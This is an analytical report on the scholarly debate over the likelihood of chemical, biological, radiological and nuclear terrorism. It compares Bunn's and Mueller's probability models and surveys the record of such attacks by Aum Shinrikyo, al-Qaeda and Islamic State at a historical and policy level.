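Leitenberg also objected to the way the US government studied the threat. Its contractors and laboratories simulated clouds of anthrax and other agents millions of times, varying the wind, temperature and humidity. But they assumed the attacker already had a high-quality product, and did not ask who could have made it. Such simulations can estimate how many people an attack would kill, but not how likely an attack is. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research group, also complained that official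 work on bioterrorism took little account of what was known about adversaries' intentions and abilities.

The anthrax letters are the strongest evidence against this argument, and Leitenberg treats them as the one outstanding exception. If the FBI was right about Ivins, a skilled person can sometimes carry out a biological attack without a team or a terrorist group. But Ivins worked in the government's foremost biodefence laboratory and had the training and access that Aum and al-Qaeda lacked. His case is a reason to worry about insiders, but it is weak evidence that outsiders would find the work easy.

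The skill barrier may also be temporary. Hoffman granted that new discoveries could change the difficulties dramatically, and Bergen now expects artificial intelligence and synthetic biology to reduce them. In 2018, however, Leitenberg judged the threat from terrorists "very low" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and did not expect them to produce novel biological agents.

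### One cult as the model for many

The best-known early attack on the warnings was *The Great Superterrorism Scare* (1998), by the Israeli political scientist Ehud Sprinzak. He named three events that had persuaded Washington that disaster was near: Aum's Tokyo attack, revelations about the size of the Soviet biological weapons programme, and the discovery of chemical and biological arsenals that Saddam Hussein had hidden in Iraq. Sprinzak thought the Soviet and Iraqi arsenals did not in themselves bring a terrorist attack any closer. Aum did show that a group could want mass death, but it was a very rare kind of cult, and officials were treating it as the first of many.

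Sprinzak separated two assumptions behind the warnings. The first was that anybody with a college science education and modern equipment could make enough of a chemical or biological agent to devastate a city. He called this largely valid, though only for the few terrorists who could manage production, handling and dispersal. The second was that the world was full of fanatics eager to try, which he called "utterly false". He argued that most terrorists have political aims, want public sympathy and hope to live to enjoy the results. They also become violent gradually and announce their views along the way, so the police can usually identify dangerous groups well in advance. He allowed for exceptions, chiefly apocalyptic cults and groups seeking revenge for a genocide or facing destruction themselves.

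Aum is an awkward example for the part of this argument about the police. Sprinzak blamed the Tokyo attack on Japanese authorities who had missed years of warning signs, including a seven-part magazine series on the cult in 1989 and a 1994 sarin attack in Matsumoto that killed seven people. Allison later used the same failure to argue the opposite, quoting testimony that the cult had not been on anybody's radar screen. Both men describe the failure fairly, but Sprinzak's conclusion depends on the authorities doing better next time, and American authorities did not do so in 2001. Bergen notes that the CIA sent senior American officials a stream of warnings about al-Qaeda that spring and summer, and that the attacks still took them completely by surprise.

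Sprinzak and Leitenberg reached similar conclusions from nearly opposite premises. Sprinzak thought that few people wanted to cause a catastrophe but that some of them might manage it, while Leitenberg thought that even determined groups had not come close. Leitenberg's case would therefore weaken much more than Sprinzak's if the weapons became easier to make, while Sprinzak's would weaken much more if a new movement bent on mass killing emerged.

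### Allison's reply to Mueller

In *A Response to Nuclear Terrorism Skeptics* (2009), Allison replied to the skeptics, above all Mueller, who had set out much of his argument in articles and papers in 2007 and 2008. Allison attributed four claims to the skeptics, two of them worded more strongly than Mueller had put them. One was that nobody was seriously motivated, whereas Mueller held that terrorists had shown only limited desire for a bomb. The other was that terrorists could not possibly get the material, which Mueller considered very hard.

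**Motive.** Allison cited bin Laden's statement that acquiring weapons of mass destruction was a religious duty, al-Qaeda's announced goal of killing four million Americans, and a Saudi cleric's 2003 ruling that permitted killing ten million. He added that Ramzi Yousef, who bombed the World Trade Center in 1993, had meant to topple one tower onto the other and kill 40,000 people. This is good evidence that al-Qaeda's leaders would have used a nuclear bomb if they had one, but weaker evidence that they worked hard to get one. For their efforts to get one, Allison relied largely on the 9/11 Commission and the meeting with the Pakistani scientists, so he and Mueller had much the same evidence and disagreed about how strong it was.

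Allison's argument was stronger on the theft of nuclear material. The International Atomic Energy Agency's database listed 18 incidents of trafficking in plutonium or highly enriched uranium over twelve years. Matthew Bunn had told the Senate that almost none of the stolen material that authorities seized had been noticed missing beforehand. If owners don't notice thefts, the known cases are only a minimum. Mueller had counted ten known thefts of highly enriched uranium in ten years, totalling less than 16 pounds, far too little for a bomb, but he conceded that others might have gone undetected.

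In 2005 Porter Goss, the director of the CIA, told senators that enough Russian nuclear material was unaccounted for to make a weapon. Either theft or poor book-keeping can produce such a gap, and stolen uranium still has to reach a terrorist. Mueller doubted that a true black market in nuclear material existed. Leitenberg noted that the flow of Soviet reactor fuel seemed to stop once the German authorities ended their sting operations, which suggests that some of the demand came from officials posing as buyers.

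Allison and Mueller each cited eminent weapons scientists on whether terrorists could build a nuclear bomb. Allison cited Theodore Taylor, who thought that building one was very easy for anyone with the material, and John Foster, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory. Mueller cited Stephen Younger, a former head of nuclear weapons research at Los Alamos, who called the idea of terrorists doing it "farfetched at best", and two Swiss government physicists who agreed with Younger. Allison also reported that American weapons laboratories had built a crude device from parts that anyone could buy, at the request of Joe Biden, then a senator. This suggests that the parts are not the obstacle, but it reveals little about what a group working in hiding could do, because professional weapons designers built the device. Allison also rejected Mueller's practice of multiplying the odds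 of clearing twenty hurdles, because some of the hurdles were unnecessary or came before the attempt began.

Allison compared smuggling a bomb with smuggling cocaine. About 275 tons of cocaine a year reached Mexico on the way to the United States, and the authorities seized about 36 tons, or 13%. This is reasonable evidence of how porous borders are, but drug traffickers can test their partners over many shipments. A group with one bomb would have to trust people it hardly knew, and Mueller expected some of them to cheat the group or turn it in for a reward.

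The evidence on these four points makes nuclear terrorism look possible, but it is far from establishing the more than 50% chance in a decade that Allison had given in 2004 and repeated here. His main argument doesn't depend on that estimate. He wrote that the consequences of an attack would be so terrible that the difference between a 1% and a 20% likelihood was "relatively insignificant" in deciding how to respond.

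Allison's own figures show when the size of the probability matters. He cited a RAND estimate that a nuclear explosion at the port of Long Beach, California, would cost the world more than $3 trillion. At $3 trillion, removing a 1% risk is worth $30 billion, and removing a 20% risk is worth $600 billion. His 1995 programme for Russia's weapons would justify its $30 billion price at either probability if it removed the whole risk. If a policy costs between $30 billion and $600 billion, whether it is worth the money depends on whether the risk is 1% or 20%.

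Mueller objected mainly to policies that do great harm themselves, and his chief example was the war in Iraq. According to figures Bergen cites, the invasion and the civil war that followed killed some 200,000 Iraqi civilians and 4,418 American service members. Allison also considered the war a terrible blunder but denied that fear of nuclear weapons had played a significant part in causing it.

The two men were closer on principle than their tone suggests. Mueller accepted that even a small chance of catastrophe can justify precautions, but added that at some point the risk becomes low enough to live with. Britain, for example, could kill millions of Americans with its submarine missiles, yet hardly anyone in the United States worries about it. If both sides agree that likelihood and consequences should be weighed together, pointing to how bad an attack would be can't settle their dispute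 about how likely one is.

### A maxim before and after September 2001

The skeptics' predictions need testing too, starting with Jenkins's saying that terrorists want a lot of people watching and not a lot of people dead. He first used it in 1975, and in 1985 he still held that terrorists used the minimum force necessary. Hoffman's figures from 2000 seemed to support him. Terrorists had killed 571 Americans abroad in the 1980s but only 87 in the 1990s, and Hoffman inferred that the supposedly bloodier new era had not yet arrived, at least for Americans. He also thought the United States was giving bin Laden a stature "far in excess of what logic would dictate".

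The following year, al-Qaeda killed about five times as many people in one morning as the number of Americans terrorists had killed worldwide in the 1980s. There was a hint of this danger in Hoffman's own data, where 168 of the 176 people killed by terrorists in the United States in the 1990s died in the Oklahoma City bombing. Because one attack can kill more people than all the others in a decade, a falling average offers little reassurance about the worst case.

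Sprinzak's article appeared within weeks of the embassy bombings in Africa, though he may have finished it earlier, and it does not mention bin Laden or al-Qaeda. His claim that terrorists wish to survive their attacks did not fit the September 11 hijackers.

Jenkins changed his mind, writing in a 2006 passage quoted by Allison that many terrorists now wanted "a lot of people watching and a lot of people dead". He also showed that attacks had been growing deadlier since well before 2001. The bloodiest killed tens of people in the 1970s and hundreds in the 1980s, and by the 1990s attacks that killed hundreds had become more frequent.

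So the maxim failed as a general rule about killing. Many skeptics had also used it to predict that terrorists would avoid weapons of mass destruction. Al-Qaeda did want mass death, but it did not manage a mass-casualty CBRN attack. The skeptics were therefore right about the outcome partly for the wrong reason, and should get less credit for it. Before the 1990s, the absence of such attacks might only have meant that hardly anyone wanted to carry one out. After 2001 at least one capable group did, so the continued absence of attacks is better evidence that the weapons are hard to get or use.

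### Crude attacks likely, catastrophic ones not

Many specialists belonged to neither camp. In 2011 Gregory Koblentz, a scholar of biological weapons, divided the debate into three schools of optimists, pessimists and pragmatists. His optimists included Jenkins, Sprinzak, Leitenberg and Mueller, and his pessimists included Allison, Falkenrath and Carter. Among the pragmatists he put Hoffman, Parachini, Zanders, Jessica Stern, and Jonathan Tucker, who had edited a book of case studies of chemical and biological terrorism. Koblentz cautioned that the schools were ideal types and that the same person might argue sometimes like an optimist and sometimes like a pragmatist. The three schools drew very different conclusions from the same small set of cases.

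The middle position is that terrorists will probably use CBRN weapons crudely and probably won't kill thousands with them. Hoffman expected attacks that would kill tens of people at most but cause disproportionate fear. He thought the government was so focused on preparing for the worst case that it might neglect the more likely one. The Gilmore Commission, a panel that advised Congress on such attacks from 1999, had a similar concern. *Discarding the Cold War WMD Construct* (Mauroni, 2013) reports that the commission preferred the term "CBRN terrorism" because it considered "WMD" potentially misleading.

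Later assessments differed only a little. Ackerman and Pinson (2013), in *Gauging the Threat*, suggested that the more serious CBRN incidents may have peaked in the late 1990s, but thought that technology was making most of the weapons easier to acquire and that the biggest threat could come from individuals acting alone. Ackerman and Jacome (2018), in an article for NDU Press, judged that a true weapon of mass destruction was out of terrorists' reach in all but a few scenarios, though new technology could change that dramatically.

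The pragmatists came closest of the three schools to predicting what happened next. The anthrax letters, sent the year after Hoffman's paper, killed five people and alarmed the country. Sprinzak, whom Koblentz counts as an optimist, was also partly right, because he had warned that the real danger was mass panic after a small chemical or biological attack.

The dirty bomb fits the middle position less well, even though it is the sort of disruptive, not very deadly weapon that position predicts. Lugar's respondents had also rated it the most likely of the four. Islamic State held the Iraqi city of Mosul for years while radioactive hospital equipment sat on a campus there, and according to the Counter Extremism Project's *CBRN Terrorism* the group never touched it. Leitenberg's explanation is that the group did not know where the equipment was, so leaving it alone may not show a lack of interest.

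By 2011, according to Koblentz, both Hoffman and Stern had become pragmatists, Hoffman after starting as an optimist and Stern as a pessimist. The pragmatists' middle position is the easiest of the three to defend, partly because they rarely gave numerical estimates.

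## Two numerical models of nuclear terrorism

Two authors on opposite sides of the debate published estimates of the risk of nuclear terrorism and explained how they got them. Matthew Bunn estimated a 29% chance of a terrorist nuclear explosion somewhere in the world within ten years. Mueller estimated that any single attempt had less than a one in a million chance of success. Both multiplied the probabilities of the steps a group would have to complete, so it is possible to find where they disagree.

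### Bunn's model

In *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, Bunn (2006) began by estimating how often terrorists would try to get a nuclear weapon. He assumed that two groups in the world wanted one and had some chance of success, and that each had a 30% chance per year of making a serious attempt to get a weapon or the material for one. That comes to an average of 0.6 attempts a year, or six in a decade.

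He then divided the attempts among four routes and gave each route its own chance of success.

| Route to a weapon or material | Share of attempts | Chance of success | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft by outsiders | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Theft with an insider's help | 30% | 30% | 9% |
| Purchase on the black market | 30% | 20% | 6% |
| Supply by a government | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| All routes | 100% | | 20% |

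A group that succeeds has a 40% chance of ending up with a bomb that works, and then a 70% chance of delivering and detonating it. The chance that an attempt ends in an explosion is therefore

0.20 × 0.40 × 0.70 = 0.056,

and the chance of at least one explosion in six attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.056)⁶ = 0.29.

That is about 3.4% a year. (One line of the published calculation gives the success rate for government supply as 50%, but the total is correct only if the rate is 5%.) Bunn put the damage from an attack at $4 trillion, so the expected loss was $1.17 trillion per decade.

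He called his inputs "one plausible estimate", and his own discussion suggests that several may be too high. He knew of only three to six attempts in the previous fifteen years, which implies a yearly chance of 10% to 20% that each of two groups would make an attempt. He raised this to 30% by assuming that other attempts had gone undetected. Without that assumption, the ten-year risk falls to between 11% and 21%.

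There was also little evidence on the routes. Terrorists did not appear to have instigated any of the confirmed thefts, and none of the known cases of stolen uranium or plutonium seemed to involve a real buyer. There was no public evidence that a group had ever asked a government for a weapon. But thieves with real buyers may be the ones who don't get caught, and some research reactors that used weapons-usable uranium had only a night watchman and a chain-link fence for security.

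Bunn pointed out that the result matches the average ten-year answer in the Lugar survey, which was also 29%. This is weak confirmation, because Lugar's question also covered attacks by governments and the answers varied too widely for the average to represent a shared opinion. Scouras, in *Framing the Questions*, put their standard deviation at about 26 percentage points.

Changing one assumption at a time shows which ones matter most in Bunn's model.

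| Change | Ten-year risk |
|---|---|
| None | 29% |
| Governments never supply anything | 28% |
| Black-market purchases succeed 2% of the time, not 20% | 22% |
| One capable group, not two | 16% |
| Each group's yearly chance of an attempt is 10%, not 30% | 11% |
| The chance of making a working bomb is 4%, not 40% | 3.3% |
| Every attempt uses theft with an insider's help | 41% |

The four routes are alternatives, so their probabilities add up, and closing one leaves the other three open. Every group has to make the bomb work, so cutting the chance of success at that step tenfold lowers the total risk almost tenfold. The last row shows a weakness that makes the estimate too low. Bunn fixed in advance how often groups take each route, but a group that knew the best route would always take it.

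### Mueller's twenty hurdles

Mueller's calculation, in Issues in Science and Technology, covers only the scenario most experts considered the most likely, in which terrorists make a bomb from stolen material. He counted twenty obstacles. For example, the group must bribe insiders who will neither cheat it nor inform on it, and get the material across borders. It must assemble a skilled team whose absence from home won't raise suspicion, and keep the work secret for months. Finally, it must smuggle the bomb to reliable collaborators in the target country.

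He first gave the terrorists an even chance at each obstacle, which he considered heavily biased in their favour:

(1/2)²⁰ = 1 in 1,048,576.

He then tried a chance of one in three, which he thought somewhat more realistic:

(1/3)²⁰ = 1 in about 3.5 billion.

The second answer is more than 3,300 times smaller than the first, although the chance at each hurdle fell only from 50% to 33%. Nobody knows whether the chance of keeping a secret team loyal is closer to 50% or 33%. The next table shows how the chance of success per attempt depends on the number of hurdles and the odds at each.

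| Independent hurdles | One in three at each | Even odds at each | Nine in ten at each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 27 | 1 in 8 | 73% |
| 10 | 1 in 59,049 | 1 in 1,024 | 35% |
| 20 | 1 in 3.5 billion | 1 in 1.05 million | 12% |

Mueller's figures are for a single attempt, but the risk stays very low even if terrorists try several times. With Bunn's six attempts in a decade, the even-odds version gives a ten-year risk of about 1 in 175,000. Reaching Bunn's 29% would take about 360,000 attempts.

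Whether the hurdles are independent matters far more. Multiplying the figures is correct only if each one is the chance that a group clears that hurdle after clearing all the earlier ones. A group that has obtained uranium unnoticed is probably more competent than most, and so more likely to clear the later hurdles. Suppose that one group in a hundred has a 95% chance at every hurdle and the other 99 have a 50% chance. The average chance at any one hurdle is then barely above 50%, but a group picked at random has about a 1 in 280 chance of clearing all twenty. Multiplying the averages would give 1 in 877,000.

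Dependence between steps can also reduce the terrorists' chances. If the owner notices the theft, the search makes every later step harder, and Mueller expected an immediate chase after an armed theft. His method could allow for this by lowering the odds for later steps, but a uniform figure for all twenty hurdles can't reflect dependence in either direction.

Terrorists can also choose among hurdles, which a fixed list doesn't account for. Allison objected that some of the twenty hurdles were unnecessary. At even odds, each hurdle removed doubles the chance of success, so removing five makes it 32 times higher. If a group had two independent ways past each hurdle and could try the second after the first failed, its chance at each would rise from 50% to 75%, and its chance of clearing all twenty would rise to about 1 in 315. Assuming a second try favors the terrorists, since a failed first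 try may end in arrest.

### The number of steps

Mueller's odds per step are about the same as Bunn's, so his tiny number does not come from thinking each step was very hard. Bunn has three successive stages, with chances of 20%, 40% and 70%. Their geometric mean is 38%, which lies between Mueller's one in three and his even odds.

So the disagreement comes from the number of steps. If Mueller's even odds applied to each of Bunn's three stages, the chance per attempt would be 12.5%, more than twice Bunn's own figure, and six attempts would give a 55% risk per decade. Even with a one-in-three chance at each stage, the risk per decade would be 20%. Conversely, a group would need an 87% chance at each of twenty hurdles to match Bunn's 5.6% per attempt. No plausible change to any one of Bunn's inputs has a comparable effect. To get down to one in a million per attempt by changing only the chance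 of making a working bomb, he would have had to put that chance at about 1 in 150,000.

Dividing a task into smaller parts doesn't make it harder. If the chance of making a working bomb is 40% and the work is divided into eight equally difficult steps, each step must have about an 89% chance of success. Giving each step an even chance instead lowers the estimate from 40% to 1 in 256 without any new evidence about terrorists. Mueller's even odds are therefore generous only if each obstacle is hard to overcome on its own, which he asserted but did not show.

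Bunn's coarse stages have the opposite weakness, because it is easy to overlook ways a stage could fail and so give it too high a probability. Mueller's list of hurdles helps correct this, but it would support his number only if someone estimated the odds of clearing each hurdle separately, given success at the earlier ones.

### Many imperfect barriers

After failing to kill Margaret Thatcher in 1984, the IRA said that it had to be lucky only once, while she would have to be lucky always. Reason's *Who's Still Afraid of Osama?* reported that Mueller reversed this line for nuclear terrorism, where the attacker needs every step in a long chain to succeed, so the defender needs only one to fail.

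Michael Levi based a strategy on similar reasoning in his 2007 book *On Nuclear Terrorism*. According to *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk* (Downes and Hobbs, 2017), Levi analysed defensive measures together as a layered system and wanted a defence ready to take advantage of many different terrorist approaches. In such a system, a barrier can be worth having even if it usually fails. Five independent barriers that each stop only 30% of attempts together stop 83% (1 − 0.7⁵).

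Bunn was more doubtful about the later barriers. He compared detecting nuclear material at the American border to a football team defending at its own goal line, if that line were thousands of kilometres long. Smugglers could choose crossings without detectors, and material could be anywhere once it had left a guarded building. He therefore wanted most of the effort to go into guarding material at its source.

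The two views conflict less than they seem to. A detector still makes smugglers more likely to fail if they avoid it by taking a longer route with more accomplices. But a barrier that terrorists can see and easily avoid lowers their chance of success by less than the multiplication implies. Levi's argument also doesn't depend on Mueller's numbers, because a layered defence can greatly reduce even a substantial risk.

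### What such models are good for

Downes and Hobbs found that published estimates of the likelihood of nuclear terrorism differed by up to nine orders of magnitude, from Allison's "more likely than not" to Mueller's one in three billion. They treat both as annual probabilities, but Allison's covered a decade and Mueller's a single attempt. When both are converted to yearly risks using Bunn's rate of attempts, they still differ by a factor of almost 400 million.

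They argue that such disagreement is to be expected for a "virtual risk", the risk scholar John Adams's term for a danger with too little data to support a meaningful probability. An expert can judge an unusual event by comparing it with similar events whose frequency is known. There are plenty of these for road accidents or cholera but hardly any for nuclear terrorism, and expertise can't make up for the lack. Bunn's odds for the black market, for example, were based on the cases of Aum and al-Qaeda, both of which had failed to buy what they wanted.

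They also object to the type of model. Bunn and Mueller both used a version of an event tree, which engineers use to estimate the risk of failures in systems such as nuclear reactors. Unlike a valve in a reactor, terrorists change their plans when new safeguards are added. After airports installed metal detectors, hijackings fell, but terrorists turned to other hostage-taking and to assassinations, which killed about as many people. Bunn acknowledged that terrorists might respond to better security by recruiting more people and buying better weapons, but he had no way to include this in his calculation.

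The US National Research Council made a related criticism in a 2008 report on bioterrorism, which Downes and Hobbs cite. An analyst using an event tree has to enter the probability that terrorists will choose each course of action. But much of the analyst's task is to work out how terrorists will choose given the defences they face, so these probabilities should be outputs of the model rather than inputs.

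These are good reasons to distrust both the 29% and the one in three billion, but especially Mueller's one in three billion. He gave no data for the odds at his hurdles, while Bunn could compare his rate of attempts with a few known cases. Scouras doubts the validity of both estimates, and of several others, because they rest on intuition or very simple analysis. Bunn would probably not have objected much, since he wrote in 2006 that nobody could calculate the risk reliably. His later report for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, *Securing the Bomb 2010*, repeated that no one knew the real likelihood.

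Downes and Hobbs think analysts should keep using such models, because they help analysts organise an argument and see exactly where experts disagree, so that researchers know what to study next. They recommend that groups of experts work through a model together, because no one person knows enough about smuggling, physics and terrorist decisions. They also suggest separate models for parts of the problem, such as the black market, and methods that account for how terrorists and governments react to each other.

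Analysts can also use a model to compare policies when they can't establish the size of the risk. Bunn considered a security programme that halved the success of thefts, cut black-market success by 40% and led groups to make 20% fewer attempts. In his model, the programme lowered the ten-year risk from 29% to 14%. If the chance of making a working bomb is 4% instead of 40%, it lowers the risk from 3.3% to 1.5%, again by slightly more than half. Someone who thinks Bunn's figure for bomb-making is ten times too high can therefore accept his estimate of the programme's relative effect, but not his estimate of how much money the programme is worth.

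Bunn's comparison of the security programme with a counterterrorism policy contains an error. The counterterrorism policy removed a fifth of the groups and made the rest 40% less likely to succeed. Bunn reported that it cut the ten-year risk to 9.4%, clearly better than the security programme, but he started from 3.4%, the yearly risk, instead of 5.6%, the chance per attempt. With the correct figure, the policy leaves a ten-year risk of about 15%, and the two policies are almost equally effective.

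## What terrorists did with such weapons

Bunn had to guess how often terrorists try to get a nuclear weapon, because he knew of six attempts at most. The record for chemical and biological weapons is much longer, and calculating with it requires separate counts of attempts, uses and mass-casualty successes. An attempt is any effort to get or use a weapon, including plots that the police stopped or the plotters abandoned. A use is an attack in which somebody released the agent. A mass-casualty success is a use in which the agent itself killed at least 100 people, the threshold for Schmid's list of the deadliest terrorist attacks.

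### Biological weapons

The biological attack that made the most people ill came a decade before the warnings of the 1990s. In 1984, followers of the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh, who had a commune in Oregon, contaminated salad bars in local restaurants with salmonella. The attack made 751 people ill, 45 of whom were hospitalized, and killed no one, according to Surf Wiki's *Bioterrorism*. According to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Going Viral*, a 2022 study of the covid pandemic's effect on bioterrorism, the cult only wanted to keep people from voting in a local election. The absence of deaths therefore doesn't mean the attack failed.

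Tin, Sabeti and Ciottone (2022), in *Bioterrorism*, found 33 biological attacks between 1970 and 2019 in the Global Terrorism Database, a public list of more than 200,000 incidents. The attacks killed nine people and injured 806, and the Oregon poisonings alone would account for about 93% of the injuries. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) reported that only three of the biological attacks in the database had caused more than one casualty.

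Some groups did want to kill on a vast scale. In the 1970s a small environmentalist group in Chicago called RISE sought biological weapons to wipe out most of humanity, but failed. Aum Shinrikyo tried much harder, working on anthrax and botulinum toxin between 1990 and 1995, but apparently harmed nobody with either. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists attributes this to some mixture of delusion, a short attention span, bumbling and possibly sabotage. Leitenberg blames the cult's lack of competent staff and of a dangerous anthrax strain. He adds that it never had the microbe that makes botulinum toxin, although many professional journals reported that it had produced the toxin.

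Seiichi Endo, who led Aum's biological work, had a master's degree and a background in virology. He told two colleagues, a metallurgist and a physician, that he had mastered in two weeks a laboratory technique that a postdoctoral researcher elsewhere in Japan had failed at for six months and then had to go abroad to learn. Their training did not equip them to check his claim.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists describes pessimists as believing that just a few missteps prevented a horrific outcome. If bumbling was Aum's main problem, a better-run cult with the same money might have succeeded. On Leitenberg's account, Aum was much further from success because, however well it managed everything else, it had no working agent to spread.

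Al-Qaeda's biological programme in Afghanistan ended with the American invasion in late 2001. Leitenberg calls it a mildly serious effort, poorly carried out. The group paid a Pakistani microbiologist with a doctorate to obtain equipment and a dangerous strain of anthrax, but he failed. His failure matters more than the thin qualifications of the man running the programme, because it shows that al-Qaeda found someone with real training and still got nothing. But he handled only part of the work, as a buyer outside the programme, so his failure shows little about what a team of people with his training could have done.

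The anthrax letters sent to American journalists and members of Congress in the autumn of 2001 were the only biological attack of the period to kill several people. Five people died and another 17 fell ill, according to *Corona and Bioterrorism* (Blum and Neumann, 2020). The letters contained slogans such as "Death to America", but the FBI blamed Bruce Ivins, a US Army biodefense researcher, alone.

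That finding remains open to doubt. Ivins killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the case. In 2011 a National Research Council committee that had reviewed the laboratory work concluded that the science alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. The FBI's other evidence, including Ivins's behaviour and working hours, was circumstantial. Even if the FBI was wrong about Ivins, the quality of the material suggests somebody with professional skill and access, though a conviction would have been stronger evidence of this.

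The letters were also far more disruptive than deadly. Thirteen years later, the federal budget for biological defence was nearly 11 times its size at the time of the attacks, according to a 2023 analysis by Tin, Cheng and colleagues of non-state actors' use of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Since then terrorists interested in biology have mostly turned to ricin, a plant toxin that can kill individuals but is poorly suited to killing crowds. Three cases became well known:

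- **Britain, 2003.** Kamel Bourgass, a militant linked to al-Qaeda, tried to make ricin. The authorities interrupted the plot before anyone had produced the toxin.
- **Cologne, 2018.** German authorities identified the maker as Sief Alla H., a Tunisian supporter of Islamic State. Blum and Neumann, apparently writing about the same case though they date it to 2017, report a small amount of ricin, which killed only the hamster he tested it on.
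- **Gujarat, 2025.** Indian authorities arrested a doctor linked to Islamic State's Afghan affiliate who was carrying raw material for ricin.

Bergen notes in his 2026 article for the Combating Terrorism Center that none of these men used the poison on anyone. Blum and Neumann wrote that jihadists had murdered tens of thousands of people by 2020, none of them with a biological agent.

### Chemical weapons

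Aum had more success with chemical weapons. In June 1994 it released sarin in the city of Matsumoto, near the homes of judges who were hearing a case against it. Seven people died at the time and hundreds fell ill. The following March, the cult killed about a dozen people in the Tokyo subway. *Terrorism-Related Attacks in East Asia from 1970 through 2020* reports that 5,500 people were injured in Tokyo, more than in any other attack in the region.

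Many of those 5,500 had slight symptoms or none. START, the University of Maryland's terrorism research centre, counts at least 5,845 people injured by CBRN agents in all attacks worldwide since 1990. If Tokyo accounted for 5,500 of them, only 345 would be left for Matsumoto and every other attack, so START must be using a much lower figure for Tokyo. Injury counts from other sources are likely to differ in this way too.

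Aum's leader hoped to start a war between Japan and the United States and to topple the Japanese government. Leitenberg attributes the modest result partly to haste in making the sarin. Masami Tsuchiya, who led the chemical work, had a master's degree in organic chemistry and so was working in his own field. Aum's chemical and biological programmes had the same money, leadership and freedom from the police, but only the chemical one killed anybody. One cult is a small sample, but the contrast suggests that the right specialist mattered more than a large budget.

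Insurgents in Iraq had easy access to containers of chlorine because the country uses it to treat water. Al-Qaeda in Iraq attached it to bombs from late 2006 to mid-2007, and the death toll is disputed, as described earlier. Charles Faddis, who ran the CIA's operations against the network, told Bergen that the gas itself was killing nobody. The campaign may have ended partly because American forces killed or captured many of the bombers and partly because the gas added so little to the explosives.

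Other Iraqi insurgents wanted real chemical weapons. From late 2003 a Sunni group known as the al-Abud network hired two chemists in turn to make nerve agent and mustard agent, which blisters the skin and lungs. Leitenberg judges both chemists incompetent. The group ended up with a very small number of mortar rounds containing chemicals, and American investigators had dismantled it by June 2004. Insurgents also found old chemical shells from Saddam Hussein's arsenal and put them into roadside bombs, which exploded as usual but with little effect from the chemicals.

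Islamic State had far greater advantages. It had some 30,000 fighters, drew 40,000 recruits from around the Muslim world, and at its height taxed a population larger than New York City's. It began using chlorine and industrial chemicals in 2014 and made mustard agent in 2015. Leitenberg considers this the first time a terrorist group had successfully produced a military chemical agent since Aum made sarin 22 years earlier. One French recruit appears to have been responsible for the work. The group made only a small amount of poor-quality agent, which it fired in mortars and rockets not designed for chemicals.

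A private count cited by Leitenberg lists 76 alleged chemical attacks by Islamic State up to October 2017, 48 in Iraq and 28 in Syria. Mustard agent was allegedly used in 17 and chlorine in 28, with no agent specified for the rest. International inspectors confirmed only a handful of the mustard cases, and much of the information came from the Syrian government and Islamic State, both of which gained from exaggeration. Leitenberg found no reported deaths, although Iraqi officials blamed a 2016 attack on the town of Taza for the death of a three-year-old girl. Even if all 76 attacks were real, they killed very few people for an organisation of that size.

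Binder (2025) argues in *Foundational Datasets*, a summary of START's data, that insurgents' chemical weapons have become more sophisticated over the past 40 years, but Bergen thinks Islamic State was not much more advanced than its predecessor in Iraq. Making mustard agent takes more skill than opening a chlorine tank, so Binder is right that the weapons became more sophisticated, but the extra skill had not yet led to more deaths.

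Chemical attacks have also become rarer. *Changing patterns in chemical terrorism 1970–2021* (Castro-Delgado, Campillo Palma and colleagues, 2025) counts 353 incidents in the Global Terrorism Database, with a peak of 32 in 2016 and only three to five a year in 2020 and 2021. The total includes attacks with acid and tear gas, so most incidents had no potential to kill hundreds. START's data show the same rise and fall, and START attributes the last surge, from 2014 to 2017, to Islamic State. Since 2021 START has recorded attacks only in Ukraine and Russia.

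### Radiological and nuclear weapons

No terrorist has detonated a nuclear weapon, and START's 18 nuclear cases are all attempts to acquire material. Tin, Cheng and colleagues counted 57 radiological cases between 1990 and 2020, which caused 50 injuries and no deaths. Few of these were attacks, and the last attack START recorded was in 2009.

The best-known incident was closer to a threat than an attack. In November 1995 Chechen separatists directed a Russian television crew to a container of radioactive caesium in a Moscow park, but they did not disperse it. In 2016 Belgian investigators discovered that terrorists had been watching an employee of a reactor that used highly enriched uranium. The surveillance could have been the start of a theft or a kidnapping, but it ended well before the terrorists could obtain any material.

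Islamic State obtained a little uranium from a university physics laboratory in Mosul. Leitenberg thinks a bomb containing it would only have frightened people. An industrial radiation source that went missing in Iraq also caused alarm, but the group never had it, and the authorities recovered it. These cases are too few, and mostly too far from an attack, to judge from them how hard a dirty bomb would be to use. They do show that groups rarely tried hard to get one, even though hospitals and industry use radioactive material all over the world.

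### Counting attempts, uses and successes

The totals differ because researchers count different events. The Global Terrorism Database starts in 1970 and leaves out plots that never reached an attack. START's *Profiles of Incidents Involving CBRN and Non-state Actors (POICN) Database* starts in 1990, so it misses the Oregon poisonings, but it includes failed attempts, plots and the beginnings of plots. *Pick Your POICN* (Binder and Ackerman, 2019) introduced it to other researchers when it held the 517 events that Ackerman and Jacome used. START has since added more years and newly discovered older cases. Both databases exclude ordinary crime, though the line is sometimes hard to draw.

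*Potential biological weapons threats* cites a National Defense University study by Seth Carus that covered crime as well as terrorism. Carus confirmed more than 100 cases in the twentieth century in which people illicitly used, sought or threatened to use biological agents. The perpetrators acquired an agent in 29 of those cases and used it in 19. Ten people are known to have died.

| Source | Period | What it includes | Count |
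|---|---|---|---|
| *Potential biological weapons threats* | 20th century | Biological cases, including crimes and threats | Over 100, with 19 uses |
| *Going Viral* | 1970–2019 | Biological attacks in the Global Terrorism Database | 38 |
| Tin and colleagues, 2022 | 1970–2019 | The same | 33 |
| Castro-Delgado and colleagues | 1970–2021 | Chemical attacks in the Global Terrorism Database | 353 |
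| Binder and Ackerman | 1990–2017 | CBRN attacks, attempts and plots | 517 |
| Tin and colleagues, 2023 | 1990–2020 | CBRN attacks, attempts and plots | 565 |
| Binder | 1990–2024 | CBRN attacks, attempts and plots | 593 |

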